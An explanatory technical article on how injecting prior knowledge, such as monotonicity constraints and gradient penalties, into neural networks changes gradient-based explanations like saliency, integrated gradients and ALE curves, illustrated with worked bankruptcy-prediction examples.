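# How injecting prior knowledge into a neural network changes its gradient-based explanations

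## What knowledge injection and gradient-based explanations are

Knowledge injection uses information from outside the training examples to constrain what a neural network learns. For example, a bank training a network to predict bankruptcies might require the predicted risk to fall as profit rises, because its analysts know before seeing any data that profit protects a firm. Repetto (2021), in *Multicriteria interpretability driven Deep Learning*, trained networks in roughly this way on data about Polish manufacturers. The requirement is an example of monotonicity, which means that raising a feature either never lowers the output or never raises it. *Monotonic classification* (Cano, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in the opposite direction, where a higher debt ratio should never bring a lower risk of bankruptcy.

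The bank also has to explain its decisions. When it refuses a loan, the firm or a regulator may want to know which of the firm's figures counted against it, and how heavily. Many explanation methods work this out from the network's slopes, which are how fast the predicted risk rises or falls as each figure changes. The rule about profit is about one of those slopes, so the explanations may differ between the network trained with the rule (the informed model) and a comparison network trained without it (the uninformed model).

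### Two gradients that are easy to confuse

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers inside it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the usual feed-forward form as

$$f(x)=W^m\phi(W^{m-1}\phi(\dots\phi(W^1x+b^1)\dots)+b^{m-1})+b^m$$

Here $x$ holds the input features of one firm, the matrices $W$ hold the weights, the vectors $b$ add constants, and $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function. $\phi$ is often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. "Weights" usually includes the constants as well, and $\theta$ stands for all of them together.

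Training lowers a loss, a single number that measures how far the predictions lie from the known outcomes. With squared error, the loss over $n$ firms with outcomes $y_i$ is

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)^2$$

Training computes the parameter gradient, $\partial L/\partial\theta$, on fixed data and moves each weight a small step against it. The input gradient, $\partial f/\partial x$, is computed with the weights fixed and measures how much the predicted risk changes when profit, cash or debt changes slightly. When training has converged, the parameter gradient is near zero, but the input gradient can have any size and either sign.

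Part of the confusion arises because backpropagation computes both. Textbooks can add to it. The chapter *Saliency Maps* in Molnar's *Interpretable Machine Learning* describes the simplest explanation method as taking "the gradient of the loss function" with respect to the input pixels, but its formula correctly differentiates the network's score for a class. The difference matters because the gradient of the loss also depends on the prediction error. For one firm under squared error, it equals $2(f(x)-y)\,\partial f/\partial x$. It is zero when the prediction is exactly right, and its sign depends on whether the prediction is too high or too low, neither of which helps explain why the network predicted that risk.

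Some forms of knowledge injection use both the parameter gradient and the input gradient in training. For example, the bank can add a gradient penalty, a term that increases the loss whenever predicted risk rises with profit. The loss then contains the input gradient, and following its parameter gradient moves the weights towards values that give the network the required slope.

### Explaining a single prediction

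Saliency is the input gradient at one input $x_0$, often as absolute values:

$$\text{saliency}_i=\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x_0)\right|$$

Gradient-based explanations use derivatives because the network behaves almost like a linear function close to $x_0$, and the derivatives are that function's coefficients. For a colour image, the usual practice is to keep each pixel's largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels, as Wang and colleagues describe.

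Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the feature, $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. Integrated gradients averages the derivatives along a straight path from a reference input $x'$ to the input $x$, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

A network small enough to work through by hand shows how these methods differ. Let it have one ReLU unit and two features, profit $x_1$ and cash $x_2$, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and let it predict the risk

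$$f(x_1,x_2)=\max(0,\;1-x_1-x_2)$$

Both derivatives are −1 when profit and cash add up to less than 1. Above that, the output stays at zero, so both derivatives are 0. Firm A has profit 0.2 and cash 0.3, and firm B has profit 0.6 and cash 0.7. Each pair in the table gives the value for profit and then for cash.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 0.5 | 0 |
| Input gradient | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
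| Saliency | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Gradient times input | (−0.2, −0.3) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | (−0.2, −0.3) | (−0.46, −0.54) |

For firm A, saliency rates profit and cash as equally important, since a small change in either would change the prediction by the same amount. Gradient times input gives more credit to cash, because the firm has more cash than profit. For firm B, both methods return zeros, although profit and cash are the only reasons its risk is so low. This weakness is called saturation, and *Saliency Maps* illustrates it with the same unit, which has two weights of −1 and a constant of 1.

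Integrated gradients avoids the problem by starting from a reference firm with no profit and no cash, whose predicted risk is 1. The slope is −1 over the first 77% of the path to firm B (1 divided by 1.3) and zero after that, so profit receives −0.6 × 0.77 and cash −0.7 × 0.77. These values add up to −1, the difference in predicted risk between firm B and the reference firm. This property, called completeness, holds for integrated gradients in general. However, the values depend heavily on the choice of reference firm. If the reference firm has profit 1 and cash 1, the whole path to firm B lies in the flat region and integrated gradients also returns zeros.

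### Explaining a feature across the data

The bank may also want to know how its network treats profit in general. Write $x_s$ for the feature of interest and $x_c$ for all the others. Partial dependence is the average output when $x_s$ takes a given value and the other features keep the values found in the data:

$$f_{PD}(x_s)=\mathbb{E}_{X_c}\big[f(x_s,X_c)\big]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(x_s,x_c^i)$$

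This runs into trouble when features move together. If profitable firms nearly always hold plenty of cash, partial dependence still combines a high profit with the empty accounts of the worst firms, and so relies on predictions for firms unlike any in the data. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) as a remedy:

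$$f_{ALE}(x_s)=\int_{z_0}^{x_s}\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_s}(z,X_c)\,\Big|\,X_s=z\right]dz-c$$

*RHALE* (2023), a later refinement of the method, breaks the formula into three steps: taking the derivative with respect to the feature, averaging it over the data that occur near $z$, and adding up these averages from the lowest value $z_0$ to $x_s$. The constant $c$ only centres the curve.

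Gkolemis, Dalamagas and Diou (2022), in *DALE*, compare the two methods on the function above, with $x_1$ spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ always equal to $x_1$, so every firm has as much cash as profit. Partial dependence gives $(1-x_1)^2/2$, a curve that keeps falling until profit reaches 1. ALE gives a straight line with slope −1 up to a profit of 0.5 and a flat line after that. The flat part is right for these firms, because when profit is above 0.5, profit and cash add up to more than 1 and the predicted risk no longer changes. The partial dependence curve falls there only because it averages in firms with high profit and little cash, which the data doesn't contain.

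The definition of ALE contains a derivative, but the standard way of computing it does not. It divides the range of the feature into bins with edges $z_0, z_1, \dots, z_K$. For each firm in a bin it predicts the risk twice, with the firm's profit moved to the upper edge and then to the lower edge, and it averages the differences:

$$\hat f_{ALE}(x_s)=\sum_{k=1}^{k(x_s)}\frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{i\in S_k}\big[f(z_k,x_c^i)-f(z_{k-1},x_c^i)\big]-c$$

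where $S_k$ is the set of firms in bin $k$ and $k(x_s)$ is the bin that contains $x_s$. Apley uses such differences even when the model has derivatives. They make the method usable for any model that returns predictions, and cheap as well: one curve takes $2n$ predictions however many bins there are, against $50n$ for partial dependence at 50 points. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) is a recent example, with ALE curves for a random forest, a model made of decision trees. Its output moves in steps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and would reveal nothing.

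To turn ALE into a gradient-based method, Gkolemis and colleagues replace each difference by the derivative at the firm's own data point, times the width of the bin $\Delta x$:

$$\hat f_{DALE}(x_s)=\Delta x\sum_{k=1}^{k(x_s)}\frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{i\in S_k}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_s}(x^i)$$

The average derivative has to be multiplied by the bin's width, because a slope gives a change in output only over some distance. Repetto also replaces differences with derivatives and omits the width from his intermediate step, though his final integral is correct. Suppose the bin from 0.4 to 0.6 contains two firms, one with profit and cash both at 0.45 and the other with both at 0.55. Moving each firm's profit from the lower edge of the bin to the upper changes the predicted risk by −0.15 and −0.05, an average of −0.10. The firms' derivatives are −1 and 0, and their average of −0.5 times the width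 of 0.2 also gives −0.10. The two methods can disagree. If the firms were at 0.42 and 0.45 instead, the differences would give −0.165 and the derivatives −0.20.

Differential ALE needs only one backward pass through the neural network per firm to compute the derivatives for all features, and the analyst can change the bins afterwards without rerunning the network. It also evaluates the network only at real data points. Gkolemis and colleagues illustrate the difference with a function that equals $x_1x_2$ when the two features lie within 0.5 of each other and departs sharply from it otherwise. All their data lie within that band, but with wide bins the standard method evaluates the function outside it.

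An ALE curve computed with the standard method still reflects the input gradient, because for a differentiable network the difference between the predictions at a bin's two edges equals the integral of the slope between them. A study can report a change in ALE without computing any derivatives.

### Where the knowledge can enter

The bank can make its network respect the rule about profit in several ways. *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) surveys a large body of work on "informed" machine learning, which it defines as any machine learning that explicitly uses prior knowledge that existed separately from the data. It sorts this work by where the knowledge enters the learning process and distinguishes four entry points.

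- **Training data.** Engineers add the results of computer simulations to real measurements. The bank could add invented firms with high profits and low risk.
- **Hypothesis set.** This is the range of functions that the network can represent at all, and its architecture largely fixes it. A convolutional network, the standard design for images, has built into it the assumption that an object remains the same object wherever it appears in the picture. The bank could choose an architecture in which predicted risk cannot rise with profit.
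- **Learning algorithm.** Physicists add a term to the loss that measures how badly the predictions break a known law, for instance that water deeper in a lake is at least as dense as the water above it. A gradient penalty on profit would enter here too.
- **Final hypothesis.** This is the trained model. Its users can discard or flag predictions that contradict what they know.

For the learning algorithm, von Rueden and colleagues give a general formula. Training looks for the function that minimises

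$$\lambda_l\sum_i L(f(x_i),y_i)+\lambda_r R(f)+\lambda_k\sum_i L_k(f(x_i),x_i)$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss, $R$ discourages needless complexity, $L_k$ measures violations of the knowledge, and the three factors $\lambda$ set the balance. Since $L_k$ does not involve the outcomes $y_i$, the bank could evaluate it even on firms whose fate it does not know.

Whether injected knowledge can change a network's explanations depends on where it enters. Knowledge in the training data, the hypothesis set or the learning algorithm can alter the function $f$, and with it the input gradient. A filter on the final hypothesis leaves $f$ unchanged, so saliency and ALE for the network would stay the same, even though the bank now acts on different decisions.

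Newer work often uses other names. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, use "loss constraining" for adding a penalty to the loss, "structural constraining" for shaping the architecture with logical formulas, and "embedding" for turning the knowledge itself into numerical training input. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (2025), a systematic review, covers both injection and the reverse process, extracting symbolic knowledge from trained models.

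### An effect that few have measured

Researchers often present better explanations as a benefit of knowledge injection. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (Beckh, Müller and colleagues, 2021) reviewed work that makes this claim and listed "Research on the precise effect of knowledge integration on explainability" as an open direction. The 2023 revision, *Harnessing Prior Knowledge for Explainable Machine Learning*, drops that entry, but its discussion and conclusion both call for research to capture and measure the effect.

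One obstacle is that the field has no agreed way to evaluate explanations. Many of the papers that Beckh and colleagues reviewed did not evaluate their explanations, and those that did used different measures. The survey also included only papers that claimed improved explainability, so we can't tell from it how often injection fails to improve it. And explainability, in the sense of how well people can understand a model, is broader than the numbers an explanation method returns. For example, the saliency of profit may double after injection without anyone understanding the network better.

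Research on the general effects of knowledge injection has mostly not examined explanations. *How does Knowledge Injection Help in Informed Machine Learning?* (von Rueden, Garcke and Bauckhage, 2023) found that general analyses are rare and proposed measures to fill the gap. These cover accuracy, robustness on unfamiliar data and conformity with the injected knowledge, but not explanations.

*Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols for Enhanced Interpretability* (2024) directly compares another type of explanation for two networks, one trained on patient data alone and one that also incorporates a base of medical knowledge. The explanations are surrogate rule sets, lists of 2 to 12 rules that imitate a network's predictions, here with accuracy above 0.85. As one would expect, the rules for the informed network were closer to the medical knowledge than those for the uninformed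 one, at every list length and on every measure of similarity. But surrogate rules imitate predictions, and two networks can make similar predictions with quite different input gradients, so this result does not show how injection affects saliency or any other explanation that reads the input gradient directly.

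## Why a constraint on training should change the explanations, and when it does not

Repetto argues that injecting knowledge will affect the ALE curves because the informed network "will have a different gradient". This assumes that the constraint changes the weights that training arrives at, that the weights determine the input gradient, and that every explanation computed from the input gradient changes with it. Each step usually holds, but small examples show how each can fail.

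### Two features that always agree

Suppose a bank predicts a credit score $y$ from a firm's profit $x_1$ and its advertising budget $x_2$. In the bank's data the two figures happen to be equal for every firm, and the score is always twice the profit, so $x_2=x_1$ and $y=2x_1$. The model is the simplest possible network, with no hidden layer:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$$

The model fits the data perfectly whenever $w_1+w_2=2$. Infinitely many weights satisfy this, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (3, −1), so which of them training returns depends on something other than the data.

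Without injected knowledge, a common choice is the weights with the lowest $w_1^2+w_2^2$. These are (1, 1), with a sum of squares of 2, compared with 4 for (2, 0). Gradient descent starting from zero weights also ends at (1, 1), because the two features are equal and every step changes both weights by the same amount.

Now suppose the bank's analysts know that advertising has no effect on creditworthiness. They can add a gradient penalty on the derivative with respect to $x_2$, which in this model is just $w_2$:

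$$L(w_1,w_2)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-w_1x_{i1}-w_2x_{i2}\big)^2+\lambda w_2^2$$

For any positive $\lambda$, the loss reaches zero only at (2, 0). The informed model fits the data as well as the uninformed one, but its explanations are different.

| | Uninformed model, weights (1, 1) | Informed model, weights (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction at (3, 3) | 6 | 6 |
| Saliency | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
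| Gradient times input at (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (6, 0) |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) to (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (6, 0) |
| Slopes of the ALE curves | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0 |
| Prediction at (3, 0) | 3 | 6 |

The ALE slopes equal the weights because, as Apley shows, ALE recovers each feature's term when a model is a sum of one term per feature.

Models that make the same predictions on the data can have different gradients. When profit and advertising rise together, every model that fits the data has the same total slope, $w_1+w_2=2$. The data contain no firm in which one figure changes without the other, so any split of that total between the two features fits equally well. Gkolemis and colleagues make the more general point that a model can take any form away from the data without raising the training loss. The split matters when the bank scores a firm with a profit of 3 and no advertising, because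 the uninformed model gives it 3 and the informed model gives it 6.

An explanation that relies only on predictions for realistic inputs does not register the change at all. A marginal plot, for example, shows the average prediction among firms with a given profit. Its slope is 2 for both features in both models. The same happens with one version of Shapley values, which divide the gap between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, work out the version that fills in missing features from their distribution given the known ones. For a model that uses only $x_1$, with weight $\beta_1$, and two features of variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the average squared Shapley values are

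$$\Big(1-\frac{3\rho^2}{4}\Big)\beta_1^2\quad\text{for }x_1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\rho^2\beta_1^2}{4}\quad\text{for }x_2$$

With $\beta_1=2$ and $\rho=1$, the values for $x_1$ and $x_2$ both equal 1 in the informed model, although it does not use $x_2$ at all. Both also equal 1 in the uninformed model, by symmetry. Zhu and Apley's own measure of importance, the variance of the ALE curve, does change, from 1 for each input in the uninformed model to 4 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$ in the informed model.

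In practice the bank would probably combine the gradient penalty with weight decay, a term $\varepsilon(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ that favours small weights. If both terms are weak compared with the data term, training settles at

$$w_2=\frac{2\varepsilon}{2\varepsilon+\lambda},\qquad w_1=2-w_2$$

The weight on advertising is 1 without the penalty, 0.5 when $\lambda=2\varepsilon$ and 0.1 when $\lambda=18\varepsilon$. The explanations therefore move gradually from one column of the table towards the other, and a weak penalty may barely change them.

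Accurate networks can have the wrong slopes even without perfectly duplicated features, which are rare. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations with chaotic solutions that meteorologists use as a test case. The network explained 99.99% of the variance in held-out data. Because the equations are known, the researchers could calculate the true sensitivity of each forecast to each variable and compare it with the network's input gradient. The two could differ most where the network forecast best. Knowledge of the equations might correct such slopes, but checking forecast accuracy would not reveal the errors.

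### From the constraint to the weights

A constraint changes nothing if training would have satisfied it anyway. Suppose the analysts inject the rule that a firm's score must never fall as its profit rises, using the penalty $\lambda\max(0,-w_1)^2$. Gradient descent raises $w_1$ steadily from 0 to 1, so the weight is never negative, and the penalty and its parameter gradient are zero at every step. Training therefore takes the same path as before and ends at (1, 1), and the explanations are the same.

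An explanation may therefore stay the same because the network had already learned the rule from the data, not because the injection failed. To distinguish these cases, a study has to report how often the uninformed network breaks the rule.

This reasoning depends on the penalty having a floor, so that it stops acting once the network obeys the rule. Consider instead the term $-\lambda w_1$, which lowers the loss further the more steeply the score rises with profit. The data offer no resistance, because raising $w_1$ and lowering $w_2$ by the same amount leaves the fit intact. Only weight decay stops the drift, and the weights settle at

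$$w_1=1+\frac{\lambda}{4\varepsilon},\qquad w_2=1-\frac{\lambda}{4\varepsilon}$$

With $\lambda=4\varepsilon$ the result is (2, 0), the same as if the analysts had injected the knowledge that advertising is irrelevant. With $\lambda=8\varepsilon$ it is (3, −1), so advertising counts against a firm. The analysts expressed no view about advertising in either case, and the uninformed model already satisfied their rule about profit. Repetto's penalty, as printed, multiplies the derivative by a function that encodes the knowledge, and it has no lower bound either.

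### From the weights to the input gradient

Networks with different weights can compute the same function. For example, doubling the input to a ReLU unit gives $\max(0,2x)$, which equals $2\max(0,x)$, the result of doubling the unit's output instead. Networks with many units have a vast number of such equivalent settings, so a constraint can change the weights a lot without changing the function's slope anywhere.

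For constraints on slopes, a more direct argument does not involve the weights. If predicted risk rises with profit for some firm in the uninformed network but falls with profit for the same firm in the informed network, then the derivative at that firm has changed sign.

Knowledge about outputs does not guarantee this. Both models in the example satisfy the rule "a firm with profit 3 and advertising 3 scores at least 5", so enforcing the rule would not favor one model's gradients over the other's. A network can also satisfy a logical rule by saturating, which makes the input gradients used for explanation almost zero.

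The gradient can also change when the predictions hardly do. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add a ripple $\epsilon\sin(mx)$ to a network's loss. The loss changes by at most $\epsilon$, but its derivative with respect to each feature can change by as much as $m\epsilon$, which is large if the ripple is fast enough. The same trick works on the credit score:

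$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_2+0.001\sin(1000x_1)$$

Every prediction stays within 0.001 of the original, but the derivative with respect to profit is now $1+\cos(1000x_1)$, which ranges from 0 to 2 depending on the firm's exact profit. Profit could appear irrelevant, or twice as important as before, if judged by saliency at a single firm. The ALE curve moves by a few thousandths at most, because the ripple's rises and falls cancel when added up. Part of the difference in saliency between an informed and an uninformed network may come from similar roughness and be unrelated to the injected knowledge.

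### Class scores and class probabilities

Many networks that sort inputs into classes have two outputs per class, and each has its own input gradient. The last layer computes a score $z_c$ for each class $c$, also called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive how the two gradients are related. In slightly rearranged form, their result is

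$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x}=p_c\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x}-\sum_i p_i\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x}\right)$$

The slope of a class's probability depends on the difference between the slope of its score and the probability-weighted average slope of all the scores. A feature that raises every score equally therefore doesn't change any of the probabilities.

This creates a loophole for knowledge injection. Suppose a network has a bankruptcy score of $2x$ and a solvency score of $x$, where $x$ is profit. The bankruptcy score pulls ahead as profit grows, so the predicted probability of bankruptcy rises with profit, which the bank knows to be wrong. The bank adds a penalty on any positive slope of the bankruptcy score. Training can remove the penalty by subtracting $3x$ from both scores:

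| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy score | $2x$ | $-x$ |
| Solvency score | $x$ | $-2x$ |
| Bankruptcy score minus solvency score | $x$ | $x$ |
| Slope of the bankruptcy score | 2 | −1 |

Saliency computed from the bankruptcy score now agrees with the analysts that profit lowers the score. But the difference between the scores is the same as before, as are all the probabilities and decisions, so the bank's model still has the error.

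Srinivas and Fleuret prove more generally that adding any function $g(x)$ to all the scores adds its gradient to each score's gradient without changing the probabilities or the training loss. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on an image classifier, where altering the network badly distorted heatmaps based on scores but did not change those based on probabilities. Lerma and Lucas point out that this could happen without tampering, since two ordinary training runs could in principle end with the same probabilities but very different score gradients.

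Yet in ordinary networks, score gradients tend to highlight sensible parts of an image, even though the loss does not require it. Srinivas and Fleuret suspect that the scores also contain an implicit model of what images in each class look like. To test this, they trained versions of an image classifier with different constraints on its derivatives. The ordinary network reached 78.01% accuracy, compared with 76.60% for a version with a penalty on the size of the score gradient and 72.20% for one with a penalty designed to improve the implicit model. They then replaced the pixels that each network's gradients rated least important and measured how much accuracy the network kept. These two versions kept more than the ordinary network, and a version trained to have a worse implicit model kept the least.

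This is evidence that constraints on training can change gradient-based explanations with a modest loss of accuracy. It is only indirect evidence about knowledge injection, because none of the constraints encoded a fact about how particular features affect the classes. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using score gradients to interpret a network.

Probability gradients have a weakness of their own. With two classes, the formula above becomes

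$$\frac{\partial p_1}{\partial x}=p_1(1-p_1)\left(\frac{\partial z_1}{\partial x}-\frac{\partial z_2}{\partial x}\right)$$

The factor $p_1(1-p_1)$ is 0.25 when the probability is 0.5 but 0.0099 when it is 0.99. If a constraint doubles the slope of the score difference from −1 to −2, the slope of the probability at 0.99 goes from about −0.01 to −0.02, which is easy to miss on a plot.

The difference $z_1-z_2$ avoids both problems. It equals the log-odds, $\log(p_1/p_2)$, which do not change when both scores shift together and do not flatten out as the probabilities approach 0 or 1. Apley used log-odds for the ALE curves of a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. A network with a single output for two classes, like those Repetto describes for predicting bankruptcy, normally has the log-odds as its only score. The slope of that score always has the same sign as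 the slope of the probability, so the loophole doesn't exist.

### From the input gradient to the explanation

A particular explanation may stay the same even when the input gradient has changed. Gradient times input is zero for any feature whose value is zero, whatever the gradient. For a firm with no profit and no advertising, injection changes saliency from (1, 1) to (2, 0), but gradient times input is (0, 0) before and after.

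Zero inputs are common, partly because engineers often standardise features by subtracting the mean. A firm with average profit then has a standardised profit of zero. In the Lorenz-63 network, Higgs and colleagues found the highest saliency near the centre of the system, where two of the three variables are close to zero and small changes can lead to very different forecasts. Gradient times input gave those two variables little credit there. Integrated gradients likewise gives zero credit to a feature that equals its reference value.

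Absolute saliency does not show when a derivative changes sign. Suppose the uninformed model had started training from the weights (2, −2) instead of (0, 0). Gradient descent would have raised both by the same amount and ended at (3, −1), which also fits the data perfectly. If the analysts then inject the knowledge that each unit of advertising adds 1 to the score, the weights become (1, 1). The derivative for advertising changes from −1 to 1, but its absolute saliency is 1 before and after. This makes absolute saliency a poor choice for studying monotonicity constraints, which restrict only the sign of a slope.

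ALE keeps the sign but averages over firms, and opposite slopes can cancel. Let $x_1$ be profit, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let $x_2$ be 1 for firms in one industry and −1 for firms in another. The industries are equally common, and profit is independent of industry. The network computes

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$$

The derivative with respect to profit is $x_2$, so it is 1 in one industry and −1 in the other. Its average is zero at every level of profit, so the ALE curve is flat. The curve would still be flat if the network computed $5x_1x_2$ or $-x_1x_2$, or ignored profit. If the bank injected the knowledge that profit has no effect, every firm's absolute saliency for profit would drop from 1 to 0, but the ALE curve would not change. Partial dependence is flat in all these cases too.

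*RHALE* calls this problem aggregation bias and adds the standard deviation of the slopes to the plot. The standard deviation is 1 for $x_1x_2$, 5 for $5x_1x_2$, and 0 for a network that ignores profit. It is also 1 for $-x_1x_2$, because reversing every slope leaves the spread unchanged, so it does not distinguish that function from $x_1x_2$. The method in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) does distinguish them, by splitting the data into regions where firms respond alike and drawing a curve for each. Here that would give one rising line and one falling line, which would swap places between the two functions. Zhu and Apley accumulate the slopes along separate paths through the data before combining them, which gives an importance score that includes interactions. This score would show that profit matters, but not in which direction.

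Whether slopes cancel also depends on the data. Apley works through the same function, $x_1x_2$, for two normally distributed features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. The ALE curve is then $\rho(x_1^2-1)$, so the function gives a flat curve when the features are independent and a U-shaped curve when they are positively correlated. If a bank injects knowledge by adding invented firms to its training data and then computes ALE on the enlarged data, the curve may therefore change even if the network has not. A fair comparison computes ALE on the same firms for both networks.

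It should also use the same bins. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) finds that ALE estimates have both bias from the binning and sampling variance. In one of *RHALE*'s examples, with 60 data points, 5 bins gave a biased curve and 50 bins a very noisy one. A small gap between the curves of an informed and an uninformed network may just be estimation error.

### What an ALE curve proves about monotonicity

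If a network's output never falls as a feature rises, the feature's ALE curve never falls either. To see this, take two values $a<b$ of the feature $x_s$ and subtract the curve's heights. The centring constant drops out, leaving

$$f_{ALE}(b)-f_{ALE}(a)=\int_a^b\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_s}(z,X_c)\,\Big|\,X_s=z\right]dz$$

Since the derivative is never negative, its average at each $z$ is never negative, and neither is the integral. So $f_{ALE}(b)\ge f_{ALE}(a)$.

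The standard estimate of ALE has the same property. Each firm in a bin contributes the difference $f(z_k,x_c^i)-f(z_{k-1},x_c^i)$. If the output never falls as the feature rises, none of these differences is negative, so the curve, which is a running total of their averages, never falls either. Because this proof needs no derivatives, it also covers decision trees and the kinks in ReLU networks.

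A gradient penalty usually gives a weaker guarantee, because training evaluates it only at certain inputs, typically the training firms. If the penalty cannot go below zero and equals zero at all of those firms, their differential ALE curve cannot slope the wrong way, because it uses the same derivatives as the penalty. The standard ALE estimate moves each firm to the edges of its bin, where the penalty was not evaluated, so that curve could still slope the wrong way.

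The converse of the theorem is false. The flat curve for $x_1x_2$ never falls, yet half the firms have a derivative of −1. Even a steadily rising curve proves little. Keep the same two industries and let the network compute

$$f(x_1,x_2)=0.5x_1+x_1x_2$$

The derivative with respect to profit is 1.5 in one industry and −0.5 in the other. The average is 0.5, so the ALE curve is a rising straight line, even though a higher profit lowers the output for half of all firms.

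This limits what ALE curves can establish about monotonicity constraints, including in Repetto's bankruptcy study, which uses the curves as a check. If a curve slopes the wrong way, the network must violate the constraint somewhere, but a curve that slopes the right way shows only that the constraint holds on average. Confirming that it holds for individual firms requires checking the sign of the derivative for each one.

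The table below shows which changes in a feature's slope appear in each explanation of that feature when both networks are explained through the same output.

| Change in the slope | Saliency with its sign | Absolute saliency | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | ALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steeper or flatter at the input explained | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the change extends along the path | If the change survives averaging over the data |
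| Opposite sign, same size | Yes | No | Yes | If the change extends along the path | If the change survives averaging over the data |
| Any change where the feature's value is zero | Yes | Yes, unless only the sign changes | No | If the change extends along the path and the reference value is not zero | If the change survives averaging over the data |
| Opposite changes for different inputs, averaging to zero | Yes, one input at a time | Yes, unless only the signs change | Yes, one input at a time | One input at a time, if the change extends along the path | No |
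| A change only at other inputs | No | No | No | If those inputs lie on the path | If the data include similar inputs |
| Fast, tiny ripples | Yes, strongly | Yes, strongly | Yes, strongly | Barely | Barely |

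## Penalising the slope of each feature, tested on bankruptcy prediction

Repetto's bankruptcy study comes close to directly testing whether constraining a network's slopes changes its explanations. He added a gradient penalty for each of six financial ratios and plotted ALE curves for networks trained with and without the penalties.

### Training on a slope

Ordinary training does not need the input gradient. With a gradient penalty, each training step has to compute it and then work out how the weights affect it:

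1. The network predicts the risk for a batch of firms.
2. A backward pass from the output to the inputs gives $\partial f/\partial x$ for each firm.
3. The penalty turns these derivatives into a single number, which is added to the loss.
4. Another backward pass, from the loss to the weights, gives the parameter gradient. Because the penalty depends on the derivatives from step 2, this pass also runs back through the calculations of step 2.
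5. The weights move a small step against the parameter gradient.

This technique is called double backpropagation. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced it in the early 1990s to make networks less sensitive to small changes in their inputs. In his doctoral thesis, *Black-box supervised learning and empirical assessment*, Repetto (2023) names it as the basis of his method.

A network with one ReLU unit is enough to follow a step by hand. Let the predicted risk be $f(x)=v\max(0,wx+b)$, where $x$ is profit, $v=0.5$, $w=0.4$ and $b=0$. For a firm with a positive profit, the slope is $vw=0.2$, so the predicted risk wrongly rises with profit. Let the penalty be the square of the slope whenever the slope is positive, which here gives 0.04. Its derivatives with respect to the weights are

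$$\frac{\partial (vw)^2}{\partial v}=2vw\cdot w=0.16,\qquad \frac{\partial (vw)^2}{\partial w}=2vw\cdot v=0.20$$

With a step size of 0.5, $v$ falls to 0.42 and $w$ to 0.30, and the slope drops from 0.2 to 0.126. In real training, the data term would also change the weights. The penalty does not change the constant $b$, which affects where the unit switches on but not how steep it is afterwards. With a smooth activation function, the slope would depend on $b$ too.

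### Repetto's loss

Repetto treats training as a problem with three competing goals, and combines them into one loss:

$$\lambda_1 L_{\text{data}}+\lambda_2\lVert W\rVert_2+\lambda_3\,k(x)\odot\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

$L_{\text{data}}$ is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no outcomes such as bankruptcy. The middle term penalises large weights, as weight decay does. In the last term, $\odot$ multiplies each feature's derivative by the corresponding value of $k$, which encodes what the analysts know. This gives one number per feature and firm, and training has to add or average them, a step the formula leaves out. In every combination Repetto tried, the three factors $\lambda$ add up to 1, so raising the factor on the last term leaves less for the other two.

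The simplest choice for $k$ is a constant:

- $k=1$: positive slopes raise the loss, so training favours an output that falls as the feature rises.
- $k=-1$: negative slopes raise the loss, so training favours an output that rises with the feature.
- $k=0$: the analysts claim no knowledge and the slope is free.

$k$ can also vary with the value of the feature, because analysts may know how a ratio behaves in one range but not in another. For the bankruptcy networks Repetto used the same logistic function for every ratio:

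$$k(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-100x}}$$

The factor of 100 makes $k$ rise sharply around zero, from 0.007 at a ratio of −0.05 to 0.993 at 0.05. The penalty therefore acts mainly on firms with positive ratios, and the network can still learn any pattern among firms with negative ones.

### Why a linear penalty overshoots

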